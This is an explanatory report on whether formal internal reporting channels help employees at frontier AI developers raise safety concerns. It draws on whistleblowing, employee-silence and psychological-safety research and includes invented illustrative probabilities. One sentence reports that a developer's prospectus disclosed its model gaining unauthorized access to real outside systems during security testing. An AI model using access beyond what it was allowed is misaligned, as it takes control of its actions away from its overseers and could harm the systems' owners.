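# Whether formal internal reporting channels surface safety concerns inside AI developers

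## How a safety concern travels through a company

An internal reporting channel is a procedure for employees to tell their employer that something is wrong. Banks, hospitals and airlines have had such channels for decades, but frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, adopted them much later. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run the tests and read the results, so they often see a safety problem before anyone outside could. It is unclear whether a formal procedure helps that knowledge reach the people in charge, or whether ordinary conversation works as well.

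A safety concern here means an employee's belief, which may be mistaken, that a model, test, release or company practice could cause serious harm, even if no one has broken a rule. An informal route is any way of raising the concern without a set procedure, such as talking to a manager, posting in a chat channel or emailing an executive. A formal channel has a written procedure, a named recipient, a record of each report and a duty to respond. An executive's standing offer to hear concerns is an informal route, even if the offer is sincere, because nobody has to record the concern or respond to it.

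A concern surfaces when a decision-maker, meaning a person or body able to stop, delay or change the work, receives and understands it. A warning deep in a test report that an executive only skims has not surfaced. A concern can surface without the decision-maker agreeing with it, as when a board understands the concern and goes ahead anyway.

### Misconduct, hazards and disagreements

Misconduct is a breach of the law or of company rules, such as faking a test result. A hazard is a condition that could cause harm even if everyone has behaved properly. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In a disagreement about risk, the employee and the managers differ on whether a danger is acceptable, even though they may share all the facts.

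One piece of work can produce a hazard, misconduct and a disagreement. Suppose an engineer finds that a test for dangerous abilities ran with a faulty setting, which made the model look safer than it is. That is a hazard, and perhaps nobody's fault. If her manager tells her to leave the fault out of the safety report, she has misconduct to report. Suppose instead that the manager passes everything on, the company reruns the test, and the leadership releases the model because it thinks the remaining safety margin is wide enough. If she still thinks the release is reckless, she has a disagreement with the leadership.

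The person who receives her report needs different skills depending on whether it concerns misconduct, a hazard or a disagreement. Misconduct calls for an investigator who can protect the reporter, hear the accused and establish what happened. A hazard calls for an engineer who can understand it quickly and check whether other teams have the same fault. With a disagreement, there may be nothing left to investigate. An investigator who looks for a broken rule will find none and correctly close the case, without answering the reporting engineer's question about whether the margin is wide enough. Only someone with authority over the release can reopen that question.

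Legal protection also depends on the kind of concern. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, notes that many whistleblower protections across several jurisdictions center on violations of the law. Yet a developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy may break no law. The report suggests that legislators consider covering a wider range of activities, perhaps by borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting of risks from cybersecurity. That would help an engineer who reports a hazard, but it is less clear that it would help one who disagrees with a company decision, since the company may have followed its policy fully.

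Real hazards of this sort exist. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that Anthropic's stock offering prospectus disclosed incidents in which its model gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security testing. Real disagreements are harder to find because they leave few written records. Joshua Achiam (2023), who worked at OpenAI, recalled one from 2020. At a company office hours, with other people present, he told the chief executive, Sam Altman, that releasing something was a terrible idea. Altman took him seriously and asked for his advice, but Achiam still spent a long time worrying that he had gotten himself into trouble. He wrote this in praise of Altman, days after Altman returned from a brief dismissal by the board, so his account is a sympathetic one. Achiam raised his concern informally and directly with the chief executive,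 but he didn't say what the release was or whether it went ahead, so the effect of his objection is unknown.

### Four stages from noticing to acting

Most concerns have further to go. Someone has to notice the problem. That person has to speak, which many people who notice a problem never do. Whoever hears it has to pass it on, sometimes through several people, until it reaches a decision-maker in an understandable form. Then the decision-maker has to act. For a problem that really does call for action, the chance of a result is the product of four conditional chances:

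P(result) = P(notice) × P(speak, given notice) × P(pass on, given speak) × P(act, given pass on)

"Conditional" means that each chance is calculated only from the problems that got through the previous stage. This makes the multiplication exact, even if the stages influence one another. The product of the first three terms is the chance that the concern surfaces.

The table shows an invented company. None of its numbers comes from data.

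| Invented case | Notice | Speak | Pass on | Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Perfect passing-on | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Second, independent route | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.168 |
| Second route through the same executive | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| One route, but more people speak | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.168 |

In the baseline case, employees notice 80 of every 100 serious problems and raise 40 of them. Of those 40, 24 reach a decision-maker and 12 lead to action. No stage loses more than half of the problems that reach it, but together the losses leave the company acting on only about one problem in eight. Even if every concern that employees raised reached a decision-maker, the company would act on only 20, because 60 problems would still go unnoticed or unmentioned and decision-makers would set aside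 half of the rest.

A second route helps when the first fails to deliver the concern. If each route has a 0.6 chance of delivering it and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the chance that at least one works is 0.84. The result rises from 0.12 to 0.168. The company would gain exactly as much by keeping its single route and persuading more people to speak, so that the chance of speaking rose from 0.5 to 0.7. A new formal channel might do either of these things, both, or neither. It would do neither if employees used it in place of the conversation they would otherwise have had, because each concern would still have one route and the chance of it being passed on would stay at 0.6.

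The gain from a second route also depends heavily on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose the decision-maker is the board, and the 0.6 is the product of a 0.75 chance that a concern reaches a particular executive and a 0.8 chance that the executive then tells the board. Adding a formal channel with the same 0.75 chance of reaching that executive raises the chance that at least one message arrives to 1 − 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.94. But an executive who thinks a concern trivial on hearing it from a manager will probably think so again on reading it in a report. If that judgment is the same both times, the chance of the concern reaching the board is 0.94 × 0.8, or about 0.75, and adding more routes of the same kind could never lift it above 0.8. If every concern already reaches the executive, a second route to the same person adds nothing.

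Routes can share other weaknesses. A vague warning stays vague whether someone submits it through a web form or raises it in a hallway, and two channels that depend on the same overworked safety team will back up at the same time. But a second message to the same executive can still help, because two people who separately raise the same worry may succeed where either alone would have failed. This requires both people to speak up and the executive to recognize that they are describing the same problem.

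Who ultimately receives a safety concern depends partly on who holds power in the company, and Anthropic is an unusual case. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the board, and his sister and fellow co-founder Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it. An employee who writes to the chief executive and then to the chair has used two routes, but the two readers are probably not independent. Nolan describes power at Anthropic as "firmly concentrated" in the co-founders' hands, but this leaves out the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust generally has the authority to elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the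 board. A channel that led directly to those directors would be a better candidate for an independent second route. If they heard of a concern only through management's briefings, the route would still pass through the same few people.

### How far AI developers are small, high-trust organizations

People who doubt the need for formal channels often imagine a small, high-trust company where everyone knows each other and a worried engineer can simply speak up. Achiam's story fits that description well. Whether today's developers fit it depends on what counts as small and high-trust.

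Research has no single cutoff for "small". The European Union counts a firm as small below 50 employees and as medium-sized below 250, while US government research on small business commonly uses fewer than 500. Studies of speaking up at work often focus on teams, which may have a handful of members or a few dozen. In organizational research, trust usually means a willingness to be vulnerable to someone who cannot be fully monitored or controlled. The related term "psychological safety" means a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors and raise problems without being punished or humiliated. One can exist without the other. For example, an employee may trust a chief executive's competence and good intentions but still worry after contradicting him in public. Researchers generally measure both by questioning employees, so a company's description of its own culture does not count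 as a measure of either.

The leading AI developers had small workforces until recently, but none is now a small company by the usual definitions. Using figures that appear to date from late 2023, Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic had grown that year from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic had 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, according to Nolan. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), citing a *Financial Times* story based on two unnamed sources. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose workforce is far larger than either company's.

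An employee who knows 150 colleagues well enough to bring them a half-formed worry knows half of a 300-person company but less than 3% of a 5,300-person one. As the company grows, those colleagues are much less likely to include the person who could act on the worry.

Fast growth adds a difficulty that size alone would not, because employees have little time to learn who decides what, and what they learn can quickly go out of date. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, spent just over a year there while the company grew from 1,000 people to 3,000. In remarks that Willison (2025) quoted, he put himself in "the top 30% by tenure" by the end, so roughly 70% of his colleagues had been there for less time than he had. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* quotes him as saying that communication and reporting structures break when a company scales that quickly,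 and relays his remark that almost everyone in top management was doing a totally different job from two or three years before. Work ran on Slack, a workplace chat program, and hardly at all on email. Posting a concern in a chat channel takes seconds, but the right person may not read it before it scrolls away, and nobody has a duty to reply.

Still, people work in teams, and a large company can contain many close-knit ones. Anthropic's recruiting page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, describes its policy, operations and business teams as small. French-Owen found that OpenAI's teams differed widely in culture, with "no single OpenAI experience". Findings about small teams may therefore apply when an employee decides whether to tell a teammate about a concern. They apply much less well to passing the concern on, because one that starts in a research team may have to reach executives who have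 never met the person raising it. Evidence from large organizations fits that stage better, even if every team along the way is friendly.

There is less evidence on trust. On the same page, Anthropic calls itself "a high-trust, low-ego organization" whose people assume good intentions even when they disagree. It also tells applicants that on the company's mission "none of us are bystanders". This is recruiting copy, though new employees can at least learn from it what the company expects of them. A shared mission could make employees either more or less likely to raise concerns. Someone who took the job to make AI safe has a strong reason to speak up about a danger. But the same person may assume that colleagues with the same aim have already noticed it, or may hesitate to slow down an organization whose success seems so important for safety.

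Anthropic's leaders seem not to take the shared mission for granted. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reported, citing one source, that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Nolan writes that Anthropic also cautioned investors that morale could fall and employees could leave if they came to feel the company was not living up to its values. Departures would weaken the first step in raising a concern, which is noticing the problem, because people who leave over safety are likely to be among those who were looking hardest for problems.

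Equity can also discourage employees from raising safety concerns. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and press reports before the offering put its target valuation at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. An employee whose warning delays a major release could cost every colleague money, including friends on the same team. The company seems aware of this. One applicant told Axios that a culture interview included a question about how they would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety and revenue. An anonymous writer on the workplace site Blind said they had answered that they would not be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Candidates who read such posts will know what to say, so the question may reveal little about how they would behave once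 they own shares. But equity can also encourage warnings, because a serious accident could wipe out far more value than a delay. An employee who has to hold the stock for years therefore has a financial reason to want hazards found early, though that reason is weaker for anyone who expects to sell before the harm appears.

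## Why people who notice a problem stay silent

An employee who notices a problem still has to decide whether to mention it. Researchers call speaking up "voice" and knowingly holding back "silence", which is different from having nothing to say. Many of them treat the choice as a weighing of what speaking might achieve against what it might cost. In its simplest form, the employee speaks if

p × B > C

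In a simple model, an employee who notices a problem speaks up if pB > C, where p is the chance that her speaking changes the outcome, B is how much she values that change, and C is the harm she expects to suffer for speaking. Suppose she values getting a faulty test fixed at 100 points, thinks she has a 0.3 chance of succeeding, and expects harm worth 20 points. The expected benefit is 30, so she speaks. If she puts the chance at only 0.1, the expected benefit drops to 10 and she stays silent because speaking seems futile. If the chance stays at 0.3 but the expected harm rises to 40, she stays silent out of fear.

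Her manager would see the same silence in both cases, but the remedies differ. Protection that lowered the expected harm from 20 to 12 would not persuade the employee who gives herself a 0.1 chance of success to report. Someone who sees no chance of success will stay silent if she expects any harm from reporting.

The size of p depends on what happens to concerns after employees raise them. In the invented company described earlier, p would be 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If the company acted on more of the warnings it received, employees who noticed would have more reason to report the next problem. But p covers only the difference one employee's report makes. If she is confident a colleague will report the fault, her own p is close to zero, however dangerous the fault is.

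### What employees keep to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees about concerns they had not raised with their superiors. The interviewees, recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university, worked in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries, and had been in their jobs for four years on average. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

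People most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% of interviewees mentioned. Another 35% had kept quiet about how the organization worked or performed, including one man at a nonprofit who said his team generally didn't tell project directors about holes in the research process. Disagreement with company policies and decisions came up in 22.5% of the interviews, and ethics or fairness in 20%.

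The reasons they gave overlapped, and most people gave more than one:

| Reason for silence in Milliken and colleagues' interviews | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| A structure or culture closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 25% |
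| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Fear of upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive or unapproachable supervisor | 20% |

People stay silent out of both futility and fear, but much of the fear is social. More people worried about labels and relationships than about losing a job or a promotion, although in a sample this small the gap between 30% and 22.5% is only three people. It is much harder for a company to stop colleagues from finding someone tiresome for reporting a problem than to forbid managers to fire or demote that person. Milliken and colleagues suggest that colleagues first stop including the "troublemaker" in discussions, then become less cooperative, and her work suffers as a result. They also argue that treating the decision to speak up as a pure cost-benefit calculation leaves out emotion, since frightened people more easily recall stories that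 confirm their fear and may overestimate the danger.

The 85% is the share of people who had ever held back in their current organization, not the share of concerns that go unspoken. The respondents were part-time students, and the researchers asked them specifically for such occasions. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) cites a survey that comes closer to measuring the share of concerns that go unspoken. In 2018, nearly 30% of employees who had observed misconduct at work said they had not reported it. Both figures can be true, because someone who raises most concerns may still have kept quiet about one. The survey covers only misconduct, and there is no equally direct figure for hazards or disagreements.

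Of the 34 interviewees who had held back, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Wide knowledge of a problem within a team therefore did not ensure that it reached executives. Interviewees had learned to keep quiet partly by watching what happened to others.

### Unspoken rules

People may also hold back without much weighing at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, argued that many employees carry taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or out of place. Amy Edmondson is the Harvard professor best known for her work on psychological safety. The research began with interviews at a large corporation, which, by Edmondson's account in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, involved more than 230 employees of a high-tech company. Even people with suggestions meant to help the company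 had kept them back. A second study tested whether the beliefs existed elsewhere, and two more developed survey measures for five of them:

- a manager will take criticism of a product or process personally, as its owner
- nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution
- nobody should go over the boss's head
- nobody should embarrass the boss in public
- speaking up harms a career

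The measures helped predict silence even after the researchers took the better-known causes into account.

The rule about solid data could be especially harmful for safety concerns, because the first sign of a hazard is often a result that looks odd. An engineer who waits until she can prove that a test is faulty may not have her proof until after the release. The rule about embarrassing the boss fits Achiam's worry after he contradicted Altman in front of others.

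Detert and Edmondson traced such beliefs to early experience with parents, teachers and coaches. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, found that the beliefs also vary by workplace, so employers may have some influence over them. They surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organizations in Portugal, and about 23% of the variation in beliefs lay between teams. The survey captured a single point in time, so some of that variation could come from teams attracting or keeping similar people. The teams were small, averaging about four or five respondents, so the evidence applies fairly directly to small groups, though not to AI developers.

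The same survey asked respondents how far they had kept quiet over the past six weeks because they feared the consequences, and how far because they thought nothing would change. Teams with more open managers reported less silence for both reasons, but the link was stronger for futility (a coefficient of −0.75) than for fear (−0.49). A climate of openness across the whole organization had a weaker link with futility (−0.19) and no clear link with fear. This suggests that a direct manager's openness matters more than the wider organization's, and that some fear remains even under a manager who listens. In a formal channel, a duty to respond addresses the sense of futility, and confidentiality addresses the fear.

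Low status could contribute to both. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of them of healthcare workers, and found that feeling powerless plays a key role in silence. The effect was weaker under an open supervisor, according to NYU Stern's summary of the work, *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid* describes a broader pattern in research on workplace courage, in which the more courage people think an act takes, the less often it happens. This may be partly because people call an act brave when they rarely see it.

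### Intending to report and reporting

Much of the research on reporting misconduct asks people what they would do in an imaginary case, which is convenient because people who have actually reported misconduct are hard to find. *Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) cites a pair of researchers who needed four years to identify and contact 127 of them. But answering a questionnaire carries none of the serious risks that an actual report may carry.

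Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with intending to report than with having reported. A factor that looks important when people imagine a case may therefore explain much less about whether they actually report.

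Oelrich points out that the intention and behavior figures in that comparison came from separate studies with different designs, and that several factors had no data on both. He asked about both in one survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia, covering fraud and corruption. Broadly the same factors mattered for real and hypothetical decisions, but the size of their effects differed. People facing an imaginary case underestimated the influence of retaliation and of company measures such as a compliance officer, a code of conduct and training.

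The pooled correlations suggest that real decisions are harder to predict than stated intentions, but Oelrich found that some influences were stronger in real life. Oelrich's design is better suited to the comparison, though his survey still relied on employees' own accounts of what they had done. Neither result supports treating a stated intention as a forecast, which limits what AI developers can learn by asking applicants how they would feel about a costly safety decision, as Anthropic reportedly does. Oelrich also found no effect of rank or status on reporting, which seems to conflict with the accounts of interviewees who blamed their silence on being junior. Rank may affect the reporting of small everyday concerns more than the reporting of fraud, or junior people may use it as an acceptable explanation for a fear they would have anyway.

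### People who did speak

Another way to avoid relying on hypothetical answers is to study people who actually reported something. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries, and fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing. The researchers spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, press reports and academic work. They recorded a motive or fear only where they found good evidence, so most of their figures are minimums.

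At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive. A grudge played a part in at least ten cases and money in at least eight, often alongside the moral motive. Whistleblowers have an interest in describing themselves as principled. Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts to reduce this bias, but they can't have removed it completely.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers in these cases worked for the organization they reported, and roughly 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. More senior staff may be more willing to speak up, or they may see more problems. The median organization had about 38,000 employees, so these cases are weak evidence about what happens in a 300-person laboratory.

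Most of these whistleblowers had reasons to stay silent. Social pressure was present in at least 14 cases, fear of retaliation in at least 13, and doubt that anyone would act in at least 12. The fear of retaliation was reasonable, since more than half of them suffered it. Half made their first report inside the organization, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. Many apparently lost confidence in the people they had first told, or never got a satisfactory answer.

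Fear could still keep many people silent, even though many of those who spoke were afraid. The dataset includes only cases in which somebody reported successfully. Suppose 100 people witness a problem and 80 of them fear retaliation. If 10% of the frightened witnesses and 60% of the others speak, there will be 8 frightened speakers and 12 unafraid ones. A researcher who could study only the speakers would find fear in 40% of them, close to the minimum figure in the real dataset, but couldn't tell that fear had cut the rate of speaking from 60% to 10%. Beri and Baker acknowledge this limitation and gathered what they could about colleagues who kept quiet, but the information was too sparse to publish.

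### Why a low count can mean silence

A company's count of internal reports has the same limitation, because it includes only the problems that employees both noticed and reported. Suppose one laboratory has 20 faults in its safety tests. Its staff notice 80% of them and report 75% of those, which makes 12 reports. A second laboratory has 40 faults, but its staff notice only half and report a fifth of those, which makes 4 reports. The capture rate, or the share of all problems that get reported, is 60% in the first laboratory and 10% in the second. The second laboratory has twice as many faults but a third as many reports, so a low count could mean either that a workplace is safe or that its staff stay silent. In a discussion of Edmondson's work, Lean Blog (2020) says that people may be "managing the risk of telling you what they know".

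In a 1996 study, Edmondson examined medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. She expected the better-led units, where nurses worked well together, to have fewer errors, but they had more on record. A second researcher, who did not know the error figures, observed the units and interviewed their staff. He tended to find that nurses discussed mistakes openly in units with many recorded errors, and that they expected blame and hid mistakes in units with few. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably reporting more of their errors and may not have been making more. Eight units are too few to establish this firmly, and nobody could count the errors that went undetected. She still makes this argument, including in an interview with the consultancy Great Place To Work.

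In a 1999 study of 51 work teams at a manufacturing company, Amy Edmondson measured psychological safety by asking members whether they could admit mistakes and take interpersonal risks on their team. Answers were similar within teams but differed between them. Teams with more psychological safety more often asked for help, sought feedback and discussed errors, and teams that did so performed better. Members' confidence in their team's ability did not explain this behavior once she accounted for psychological safety. A team can therefore be sure of its competence and still be a poor place to admit an error, which may also be true of research groups full of very accomplished people.

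A later two-year study at Google found that feeling secure enough to contribute was by far the most common feature of the company's high-performing teams, The New York Times reported. But performing well and being willing to discuss errors within a team are different from telling executives that a valuable product is unsafe. Edmondson told SHRM, a human resources association, that people hold back far more often than they speak freely.

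### Trust, friendship and loyalty

People who think close groups need no formal channel are relying on trust to get concerns raised. An engineer who trusts her teammates expects them to forgive a false alarm and believe a real one, so she sees less risk in speaking up and a better chance that it will help. The findings on psychological safety and open managers support this. But friendship also makes it harder to report a problem that involves a friend.

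Batolas and colleagues pooled 22 experiments with 4,316 participants on willingness to report a wrongdoer. In the typical experiment, everyone read about the same misconduct, but the researchers varied at random whether the wrongdoer was close to the participant or distant. An earlier pooling, by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, had surprisingly linked closeness to a greater intention to report. Batolas and colleagues suspected that this mixed up two kinds of closeness, and split them:

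| Closeness to the wrongdoer in Batolas and colleagues' analysis | Effect on intention to report (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, such as friendship or liking | −0.46 | −0.64 to −0.27 |
| In rank, a peer compared with a superior | +0.34 | +0.23 to +0.46 |
| All experiments together | −0.21 | −0.42 to 0.00 |

d is the difference between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, −0.46 means about two thirds of the people judging a distant wrongdoer were more willing to report than the average person judging a close one. People were also more willing to report a peer than a boss. Friends at work are often peers, so the two effects may partly cancel out, but Batolas and colleagues leave that combination to future research.

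One of the experiments is unusually close to the situation of an engineer at an AI developer. Its participants were software engineers in China who knew that a project was failing and whose team leader had asked the team to hide this from senior management. Personal closeness lowered their willingness to report by 0.61 standard deviations. Another experiment about a failing software project, with Chinese MBA students, found a drop of 0.67. National culture made no detectable difference across the whole analysis, so there is no strong reason to assume these results apply only in China.

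This evidence concerns intentions, which are an uncertain guide to behavior, and it covers only misconduct. In principle, loyalty should matter less when a hazard is nobody's fault, but reporting a faulty safety test usually means suggesting that a colleague got something wrong. Competence was the topic that Milliken and colleagues' interviewees most often avoided. One of them kept quiet because his predecessor was about to retire and he did not want the man to look bad.

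These experiments also test closeness between two people, which differs somewhat from cohesion in a group. There is much less evidence on group cohesion. Only one of the experiments looked at shared group membership, and that group was gender. Theory could support either more or less reporting in cohesive groups. People tend to favor members of their own group, but they can also judge a disliked member more harshly than a disliked outsider, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. A tight-knit team might therefore shield a popular colleague but readily report an unpopular one. Beri and Baker expect the social consequences of reporting to be serious in AI because the industry is relatively tight-knit, but they base this on one writer's description of gossip among San Francisco researchers.

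A shared mission can raise both B and C, since an employee may care more about fixing a danger and also worry more about harming the company. Beri and Baker looked for that worry in their 30 cases and found that it had held people back in only 2. They judged it absent in 25. This is some evidence against the idea that loyalty to an organization is a major obstacle, but the cases cover only notable whistleblowers, who all eventually reported. They exclude anyone who stayed silent to protect an organization they believed in.

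## Informal routes through colleagues, managers and executives

Employees who do speak up usually start with someone they know. In a May 2024 Gallup survey of 21,543 US employees, half of those who had reported unethical behavior had gone to their manager first, according to Kemp, in *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved*. The worldwide edition of the Global Business Ethics Survey, ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023), covers 75,495 respondents in 42 countries. It notes that employees prefer to report to an individual they know, but gives no figure for whom they told.

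Two other sources address nearly the same question. The *2024 Ethical Culture Report* from Ethisphere, which sells compliance services, draws on nearly two million employee responses. It counts everyone that a reporting employee told, so its percentages add up to more than 100. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 frauds that its respondents had investigated.

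| Source | Reports covered | Share that went to the direct manager |
|---|---|---|
| Kemp | Unethical behavior | 50%, as the first person told |
| Ethisphere | Misconduct | 60%, at any point |
| ACFE | Fraud, where the whistleblower told a person and did not use a formal mechanism | 32%, as the first person told |

The share of reports that go to supervisors may be lower for fraud because the supervisor is sometimes a suspect. In Ethisphere's data, 36% of people who reported went to human resources and 21% to their manager's manager, but only 11% used a helpline and 7% a web portal.

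The surveys differ much more on how many people speak up at all. Among employees who had seen wrongdoing, Kemp put the share who reported it at 43%, Ethisphere at 50% and ECI at 72%. ECI (2025) found that the share in the United States fell from 75% in 2017 to 64% in 2023. Part of the gap between surveys may come from their questions. ECI asks about 26 specific kinds of misconduct, and 65% of its respondents had seen at least one in the past year, against 23% in Gallup's survey. Someone who remembers several incidents has had more chances to report one of them.

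All these figures concern misconduct. Employees are probably even more likely to raise hazards and disagreements in conversation, because an engineer with a strange test result has no wrongdoing to report.

### Why people prefer a person to a procedure

Some of the most detailed evidence on informal routes comes from 165 interviews at three hospitals in two high-income countries. The interviewees ranged from senior leaders to staff who treat patients. Several papers by overlapping groups of researchers appear to draw on the same interviews.

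One of the papers, from 2021, compares a hospital's formal and informal organization. The formal organization is the written structure and procedures for raising a concern. The informal organization is the everyday practices, social connections and unwritten ways of making decisions that coordinate the work. Interviewees often found the formal procedures frustrating, ambiguous and badly designed. Informal contacts helped them understand those procedures, clarify their own concern, and put it in terms likely to get a response. Sometimes the contacts made up for gaps and contradictions in the official policies.

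The same contacts could also keep people quiet, because they created unofficial hierarchies, made getting along more important than raising problems, and gave people ways to retaliate that no policy covered. The researchers concluded that the formal and informal organizations depend on and reinforce each other, and recommended repairing the formal procedures as well as building on the informal strengths. On this account, a company needs both a formal channel for concerns raised in conversation and colleagues who can tell a worried employee how to use it.

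Martin, Aveling and colleagues (2018), in *Making soft intelligence hard*, examined why formal channels deter people from raising concerns. Hospital leaders saw these channels as a key route for concerns and had designed them to be fair, weigh all the evidence and reach a proper resolution. That design helped put staff off, because they worried about having to turn a suspicion into hard evidence and feared being drawn into a process that imposes consequences. These worries mattered most when staff had only a feeling or an intuition, which the researchers call "soft intelligence", and some of those concerns never surfaced. The unspoken rule that Detert and Edmondson describe, against raising problems without solid data, seems to deter people more when the channel is formal.

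Before choosing a route, people have to decide whether they have a concern. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* identifies four influences on that judgment: how sure people are that something is wrong, whether the problem lies in the system or in someone's conduct, whether it seems forgivable, and whether everyone has come to treat it as normal. People also asked themselves whether the concern was theirs to raise, and a technician and a senior doctor who saw the same event could answer differently.

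These interviews show how concerns get stuck, but not how often. Nobody tracked whether concerns raised informally reached decision-makers more reliably than those raised formally. Hospitals also have stronger professional hierarchies than most AI developers. *A voice system or a voice maze*, a study based on 62 staff in three units of another hospital organization, supports the complaint about confusing procedures. It found plenty of formal structures, but staff could not always see or reach them. Staff were unsure whom to approach about what, and used other avenues not set up for the purpose.

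### Colleagues and managers

An engineer who gets an odd test result will often show it to a colleague first, since this takes a few minutes and commits her to nothing. The colleague may know that another team changed a setting last week, or may have seen the same result and be able to corroborate the concern. The two of them may be able to fix the problem right away.

Such small corrections are probably the most common kind of safety reporting. Tarrant and colleagues, in *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, drew on more than 900 hours of observation and 98 interviews in 19 English intensive care units. They argue that most opportunities to act on a concern arise in everyday interactions, long before anyone becomes a whistleblower, and they found that informal ways of speaking up often worked. This evidence is fairly relevant to AI developers because a research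 team, like an intensive care unit, is a close working group inside a large organization.

But a correction on the spot fixes only one case. If the engineer repairs her own test and tells no one else, other teams may go on using the faulty setting, and the company won't learn that some of its earlier results were wrong.

A concern can also circulate among colleagues without reaching management. *Why Talking Is Not Cheap*, an article about harmful events in healthcare, argues that employees may express a real concern by venting about a colleague or superior, so that it is mistaken for gossip and nothing changes. *How difficulties in upward voice lead to lateral voice* (Jing, Wilkinson and Mowbray, 2023) describes a Chinese hospital where staff who had trouble speaking to superiors turned to their peers. This could help explain why so many of Milliken and colleagues' silent interviewees had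 coworkers who knew about the same problem. Talking to a friend can relieve an employee's worry enough that reporting the problem no longer feels urgent. A colleague who has grown used to the problem may also talk the employee out of a correct suspicion.

A manager can do more than a colleague. A good one knows who makes the decision, can give the engineer time to investigate, and adds her own credibility to the concern when she passes it on. Employees also tend to trust their own manager more than the organization. Ethisphere found that 87% believed their manager complied with the policy against retaliation, while 77% believed the organization would enforce it. In Ethisphere's *2025 Ethics & Compliance Report* (2025), employees whose leaders held frequent conversations about ethics were 30 percentage points more likely to report misconduct they saw. Managers who hold such conversations may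 also be better managers in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

The wording of a concern tends to soften as it passes up the management chain. Suppose an engineer tells her manager that a test for dangerous abilities ran with a faulty setting and that its results are worthless. The manager, who hasn't checked this herself, tells a director that there are "open questions about the test setup". The director tells an executive that testing is complete except for some minor follow-up. Both summaries are defensible, but they give the executive no reason to delay the release, whereas he would have asked about the engineer's original statement.

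Some managers prefer not to pass concerns on. Among employees who had seen misconduct and not reported it, 11% told Ethisphere that their leader liked to keep issues within the team, and 13% feared that a report would harm the team. These employees have no route through their manager. Because a conversation with a manager leaves no record, an employee may have trouble showing later that she raised the problem, and may never find out whether her manager told anyone. A bad response can also deter later reports. Kemp reports that 9% of those who stayed silent did so because an earlier report had gone badly.

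### Chat channels and executives

An engineer who posts a concern to a group gets around a reluctant manager. The post preserves her own words, and people she has never met can add what they know. The post also makes it harder to claim later that nobody had heard of the problem.

Whether anyone follows up on a safety concern posted in a company chat channel depends on how responsible the readers feel. Suppose a channel has 20 readers, each with an independent 2% chance of following up. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With 200 equally willing readers, it would be 98%. But people in a larger channel more easily assume that someone better placed will respond. If that cuts each reader's chance to 0.2%, the chance of any follow-up falls back to about 33%. These numbers are invented, and there is little research on what happens to concerns raised this way.

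An employee who writes to an executive reaches someone who can act, bypasses people who might soften the message, and keeps a copy. Many companies invite employees to do this. Of 136 organizations in Ethisphere's program data, 94% had a documented open-door policy for executive management and 99% had one for direct supervisors.

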